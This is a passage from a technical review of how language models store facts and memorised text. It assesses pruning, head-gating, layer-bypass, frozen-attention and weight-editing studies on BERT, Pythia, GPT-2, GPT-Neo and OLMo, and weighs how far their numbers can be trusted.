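| RoBERTa-base | 11.9 | 8.0 | 8.4 | 4.7 | 0.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | 16.9 | 16.2 | 11.9 | 15.7 | 0.1 |

Both versions of BERT lost almost no factual recall when 40% of the weights in their attention group were pruned and the rest were rounded. In the feed-forward group, most of the damage came from rounding. Rounding to 8 bits alone lowered BERT-large's score from 30.5% to 4.6%, and also pruning 40% of the group left the score slightly higher, at 6.7%. A few extreme values probably made the rounding too coarse, since 8 bits should otherwise be precise enough to preserve most of the facts in a layer.

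In Vicuna and WizardLM, pruning did more damage to the attention layers, but rounding did more damage to the feed-forward layers, even when 20 or 40% of the weights had already been pruned. Since the models and the questions were the same, which layers suffered more must depend on how the researchers damaged them as well as on what they contained.

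## Text memorised word for word

Language models sometimes recite passages of their training text, such as software licences or the openings of novels. Exact wording is highly specific information, because a model cannot work it out from general knowledge alone. If a large rise in perplexity after removing a part is a sign that the part stores specific content, the parts with the largest rises should also be the ones the model needs to recite these passages.

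The usual measure is extractability. Researchers give the model the first *k* tokens of a training passage and let it continue, always choosing the most likely next token. The passage counts as memorised if the next *k* tokens match the original exactly.

Reciting a passage word for word is a strict test, since one wrong token makes the whole passage count as lost. Small errors add up, as they do in other written answers, so a small loss of accuracy on each token can cause a large fall in the number of passages recited.

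The test also counts some text that the model never memorised. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) point out in *Guess or Recall?* that a model can guess many passages from their openings, for example when the text repeats itself. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) examined passages that Pythia-6.9B could recite even though they were rare in its training data. Just over half followed templates, usually with the variable parts already in the prompt. An earlier version of the model could complete some of the passages before it had been trained on them.

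### Pruning the smallest weights

In *Pruning as a Defense*, Gupta, Waghela and colleagues (2025) infer where a model stores information directly from how much its performance drops when parts are removed. They set the smallest weights in Pythia models to zero and tested how many of 5,000 training passages each model could still recite. The table gives averages over two pruning levels, 20% and 30% for Pythia-2.8B and 35% and 45% for Pythia-12B.

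| Where they pruned | Recited, 2.8B | Perplexity, 2.8B | Recited, 12B | Perplexity, 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1.5% | 9.32 | 2.2% | 7.42 |
| Every layer, by the same share | 0.69% | 9.92 | 1.6% | 8.06 |
| Attention layers only | 0.30% | 12.93 | 0.8% | 10.79 |
| Last quarter of the model | 0.50% | 9.99 | 1.0% | 8.33 |

Pruning only the attention layers reduced recitation and raised perplexity the most. Gupta and colleagues conclude that these layers "store a considerable amount of information".

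The second row of the table casts doubt on this. Pruning every layer by the same share removes as many attention weights as pruning attention alone, and removes feed-forward weights as well. Yet the model recited more text afterwards and had a lower perplexity. Deleting extra weights can't add stored text, so the difference must come from which attention weights were deleted. Attention-only pruning removed the smallest weights across all attention layers together, so some layers may have lost a much larger share than others.

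In the last row, recitation and perplexity change together less closely. Pruning the last quarter of Pythia-12B reduced recitation nearly as much as pruning attention did, but raised the loss by only 0.12 nats, compared with 0.37 for pruning attention. No test pruned feed-forward layers alone. The measurements are also noisy, since the intact Pythia-410M recited about 1.5% of the passages in one set of tests and 0.5% in the other.

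### Removing heads without raising perplexity

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro separated the two effects much further by searching for heads that a model could lose at no cost in perplexity. They gave each head *h* a trainable number $\alpha_h$ and froze all the model's own weights. If the sigmoid $\sigma(\alpha_h)$ is above 0.5, the head works normally. Otherwise its output is zero. Training adjusts these numbers to minimise

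$$\max\big(0,\;L_{\text{gated}}-L_{\text{intact}}-\ln r\big)+\lambda\sum_h\sigma(\alpha_h)$$

where $L_{\text{gated}}$ and $L_{\text{intact}}$ are the losses with and without the gates. The first term penalises any increase in perplexity beyond a factor of *r*, which they set to 1. The second term rewards switching heads off. An on-off gate has no useful slope for training to follow, so they used the slope of the sigmoid in its place.

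With λ = 0.0001, switching off 729 heads lowers the second term by at most 0.07, so it is worthwhile only if the loss rises by less than 0.07 nats. After 1,000 training steps, the researchers kept the set of gates that had given the lowest loss relative to the intact model on any single batch of text.

They removed the heads that these gates switched off. For comparison, they also removed the same number of heads at random, averaging the results over five random selections. Perplexity is measured on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the last three columns show the number of recited passages.

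| Model | Heads left | Choice | Perplexity | *k* = 16 | *k* = 32 | *k* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 1,200 | Intact | 10.08 | 5,590 | 5,540 | 4,800 |
| GPT-2-XL | 471 | Gates | 9.16 | 315 | 473 | 1,103 |
| GPT-2-XL | 471 | Random | 146.82 | 140 | 330 | 910 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1,024 | Intact | 7.56 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 628 | Gates | 7.32 | 4,726 | 2,875 | 4,770 |
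| Pythia-2.8B | 628 | Random | 18.30 | 5,365 | 4,326 | 4,661 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 1,024 | Intact | 6.90 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 650 | Gates | 6.73 | 4,221 | 3,500 | 4,202 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 650 | Random | 17.20 | 4,905 | 4,751 | 4,310 |

Removing 729 of GPT-2-XL's 1,200 heads improved its perplexity from 10.08 to 9.16. But at *k* = 32, the number of passages it reproduced fell from 5,540 to 473, a drop of 91.5%. A head can therefore matter for reproducing specific text even if removing it does little harm to perplexity.

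The Pythia results show that a large rise in perplexity after removal is no better as a guide to how much a model can still recite. Perplexity depended heavily on which heads were removed, but recitation depended mostly on how many. In Pythia-2.8B, removing heads at random gave a perplexity two and a half times as high as removing them by gates, yet at *k* = 50 the two models recited nearly the same number of passages. At *k* = 32, the model with the lower perplexity recited fewer.

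Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro also trained gates on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word. These gates removed a different and smaller set of heads, 249 in Pythia-2.8B, but the number of recited passages at *k* = 32 still fell from 20,000 to 6,995. If a few heads had held the text, recitation should have depended more on which heads were removed. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro conclude that memorisation is spread across the attention heads. Because the recitation test is strict, another explanation is that removing any few hundred heads disturbs the predictions enough to cause at least one mistake in most passages.

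#### How far to trust the numbers

The gates were tuned on one part of WikiText-103 and tested on another, so perplexity may have fallen partly because they adapted to Wikipedia articles. The recited passages, by contrast, came from a broader mix of web text. There is no figure for how well the same pruned model predicts other kinds of text, so the removed heads may be unnecessary only for predicting Wikipedia articles.

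The random results for GPT-2-XL probably contain a mistake. In the LAMBADA experiment, random removal left 642 heads instead of 471, yet the counts are again 140, 330 and 910. Averages over different random selections are unlikely to match on all three counts, so at least one set was probably copied by accident. The Pythia counts differ between the two experiments, so they are the safer comparison.

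Some of the lost text may also still be in the pruned model. GPT-2-XL kept 6% of its recited passages at *k* = 16 but 23% at *k* = 50, so a longer opening may bring back text that a short one no longer does. But the passages differ between the two tests, and those at *k* = 50 may have been better memorised.

#### Sharper attention on memorised text

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro looked for a mechanism by examining how sharply the heads attend. They call a head saturated at a position if it puts more than 95% of its attention on a single token. Such a head passes on that token's value almost unmixed, and theories of attention's capacity to memorise rely on such exact retrieval.

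Before pruning, attention heads were saturated 1.40 times as often on memorised text as on other text in Pythia-2.8B, and 1.76 times as often in GPT-2-XL. After pruning by gates, the ratios fell to 1.22 and 1.32. Saturated heads also attended to the same token more often when the text was memorised, and pruning narrowed this difference too.

The models' confidence changed in the same direction. On memorised text, Pythia-2.8B's highest logit exceeded the second-highest by 8.79 on average, a gap that makes the top token about 6,600 times as probable as the next. Pruning cut the gap to 3.60, which makes the top token about 37 times as probable. On other text, the gap fell only from 2.01 to 1.86. This suggests that pruning did not greatly disturb ordinary prediction, even outside Wikipedia.

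The proposed explanation is that many heads together make the model more likely to produce the memorised continuation, and that pruning weakens this effect. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro stress that the evidence is correlational. Saturation and confidence fell together, but nobody changed saturation alone to see whether recitation stopped. The study also did not compare memorised text with equally predictable text that the models had not memorised, so memorised text might produce sharp attention just because it is easy to predict. Nor does the saturation count distinguish useful retrieval from attention sinks.

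### Bypassing one attention layer at a time

Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, tested a similar intervention to Liu and Liu's on six GPT-Neo and Pythia models with 1.3 to 12 billion parameters. They changed one layer at a time, keeping the output-value matrices but replacing the attention weights with an identity matrix, so that each position attended only to itself. They chose this over zeroing the layer because zeroing can make the model produce gibberish.

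Bypassing a layer in the last quarter of the model clearly reduced recitation but barely affected benchmark scores or perplexity. Bypassing an early layer stopped recitation almost completely but also reduced benchmark accuracy to the level of guessing. Bypassing a single layer affected larger models less.

Menta and colleagues support the difference between early and late layers with a bound on how far a bypass can move the vector at the last position. If that position normally gives itself an attention weight of α, the change *D* after one block satisfies

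$$\lVert D\rVert\le(1+\lVert W\rVert)\,M\,(1-\alpha)+\text{error}$$

where *M* is the largest distance between the last position's vector and any other position's, and *W* is a linear approximation of the feed-forward layer. A second bound allows the change to grow as it passes through the next block, so an early bypass has more opportunity to do harm. These are upper limits, though, and they don't predict the actual damage. The derivation also leaves out the value and output matrices, and nothing in it distinguishes memorised text from any other.

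Menta and colleagues conclude that attention in the deeper layers is primarily responsible for memorisation. It may be primarily responsible for reciting the text, but their experiment gives little reason to think the text is stored there. The bypass leaves the associations in the output-value matrices intact. Exact recitation also fell to nearly zero whichever quarter of each model they bypassed, and the four quarters can't each be the only store of the same passages.

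The bypass itself has side effects, because a head forced to attend to its own position instead of its usual attention sink adds something that later layers do not normally receive.

#### Guessing and recalling

Dentan and colleagues offer a reason why late attention layers matter more for recitation than for general ability. They trained small image-recognition networks to classify passages as guessed, recalled or not memorised, based on Pythia's attention weights. They then traced which of those attention weights the networks had used.

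The most informative attention for guessed passages was in the lower layers and often linked phrases that appeared in both the opening and the continuation. For recalled passages, it was in the last layers and fell on the few tokens just before the current one. For text that Pythia had not memorised, it was in the middle layers. Bypassing a late layer would then interfere with recall but leave most ordinary prediction intact.

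This evidence is indirect, because a pattern that helps a classifier may not be one that Pythia uses. If the account is right, late attention helps predict the next word from the words just before it, which is different from storing the passage.

### New text with frozen attention

Researchers can test more directly where a model can store text by controlling which weights learn it. Huang and colleagues took a partly trained Pythia-160M and continued training it on its usual data. They mixed in 100 passages of 256 tokens from material published after Pythia's training data ended, along with shuffled copies of those passages. In one version they trained only the feed-forward layers, in another only the attention heads, and in a third all the weights.

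When a passage appeared once in every 10,000 training examples, the model with frozen attention memorised stretches of 40 tokens on average, about 80% as long as those memorised by the fully trainable model. When a passage appeared only once in every 50,000 examples, neither partly frozen model could memorise it.

In the model with frozen attention, every change that made recitation possible was in the feed-forward weights. The attention heads still had to carry information between words, using patterns learned from other text. Removing attention would therefore stop the recitation, even though training on the passage had not changed the attention layers.

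Huang and colleagues' experiment shows that a model can memorise a passage it sees often enough without any change to its attention layers. Their conclusion that feed-forward layers are strictly necessary for memorising text word for word is too strong as a general rule, since Allen-Zhu and Li's models without feed-forward layers memorised large numbers of biographies. Pythia-160M also has only about half as many weights in its attention heads as in its feed-forward layers, so the version that trained attention alone had less capacity to learn.

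#### Borrowing parts from a model that never saw the text

When training could change all the weights, some of the memorised information probably went into the attention layers. Huang and colleagues compared a model trained on the new passages with a control model trained on the same data without them. They copied internal vectors from the first model into the second and checked whether the control model produced the next memorised token.

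For each layer, they compared copying the layer's output with copying only its input and letting the control model's own weights do the rest. If the three rates of success are $p_{\text{out}}$, $p_{\text{in}}$ and, with neither copied, $p_{\text{none}}$, the share of the effect that the control model's weights can reproduce is

$$R=\frac{p_{\text{in}}-p_{\text{none}}}{p_{\text{out}}-p_{\text{none}}}$$

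In most attention and feed-forward layers, *R* was above 50%, so these layers were largely doing what they had learned from other text. *R* was only about 30% in feed-forward layers 1 and 3 and attention layers 1 and 4, so those four layers likely hold some of the memorised information. Copying from a single layer gave at most the next one or two tokens, which also suggests that no single layer contains the passage.

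### Storing the text or triggering it

Changing only feed-forward weights can stop recitation as effectively as removing attention heads. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, did this in OLMo-2 7B, a model with public training data. Their method splits a feed-forward matrix *W* into many simple pieces:

$$W=\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,u_iv_j^{\top},\qquad C_{ij}=u_i^{\top}Wv_j$$

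The vectors $v_j$ are the main directions of the matrix's inputs, and the vectors $u_i$ are the main directions in which changing its output affects the loss. Multiplying the strengths of the two directions gives each piece a score, which estimates how much the loss depends on that piece, averaged over many texts. Pieces that many texts use score higher than pieces that matter only for a particular passage. Merullo and colleagues kept the highest-scoring pieces until they made up 60% of the total score and deleted the rest.

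Editing two of the three feed-forward matrices in each of three late layers cut the share of memorised passages that the model recited exactly from 99.9% to 3.4%. It also raised perplexity from 19.04 to 22.84, a loss increase of 0.18 nats. The edited model kept 93 to 99% of its accuracy on questions that came with a source text, but only 74 to 86% on questions it had to answer from memory. This is closer to what losing stored content should look like, because the model could still read from the prompt.

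Attention may do more to trigger the recall of memorised text than to supply the words. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) found one head in an early layer of GPT-Neo 125M that stood out on memorised paragraphs. It attends mainly to rare words, which help identify a paragraph. In one example, replacing the word "email" with a random token, about 20 tokens before the continuation began, cut the correct continuation from 50 tokens to 5. However, small changes to the head's value matrix affected memorised text more than changes elsewhere did, so the matrix could also hold part of the content.

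Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, looked for the connections that start a recitation in the same model. They shortened the openings of memorised Wikipedia passages until the model's next token would decide whether it recited the passage or wrote something new. A circuit of 141 connections, 0.43% of the total, accounted for most of the choice between the two. Disrupting this circuit also reduced correct next tokens from 97% to 12% in recitations already under way. Circuits found by studying only the continuation of a recitation were much worse at controlling whether one started.

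Lasy and colleagues suggest that a small circuit triggers the recitation of memorised text, while the text itself is stored throughout the model. This would explain why recitation is easy to stop and the text is hard to erase, but they did not test whether the text is stored that way. Their circuits also worked poorly when the researchers replaced activations with zeros or averages instead of values from specially matched sentences.

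Early layers may do more than start a recitation. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) finds that influences on memorised text are spread across Pythia-1B, but that the text is most sensitive to changes in the lower layers. This is especially clear for text that occurred often in training. Dentan and colleagues instead connect lower layers with guessing and upper layers with recall, so it is still unclear which depth matters most.

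Attempts to make models forget provide the best evidence that text can remain in a model's weights after the model stops reciting it. Huang and colleagues used two retraining methods on GPT-Neo 125M to remove memorised passages, then changed the prompts slightly, by moving the point where the opening ended or replacing a word with a similar one. The model could still recite 22% of the passages in full from the original openings, and 56% from the altered ones. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro tested their pruned models only with the original openings. Testing GPT-2-XL with altered openings would help show how many of the 5,067 passages it stopped reciting are still in its weights.
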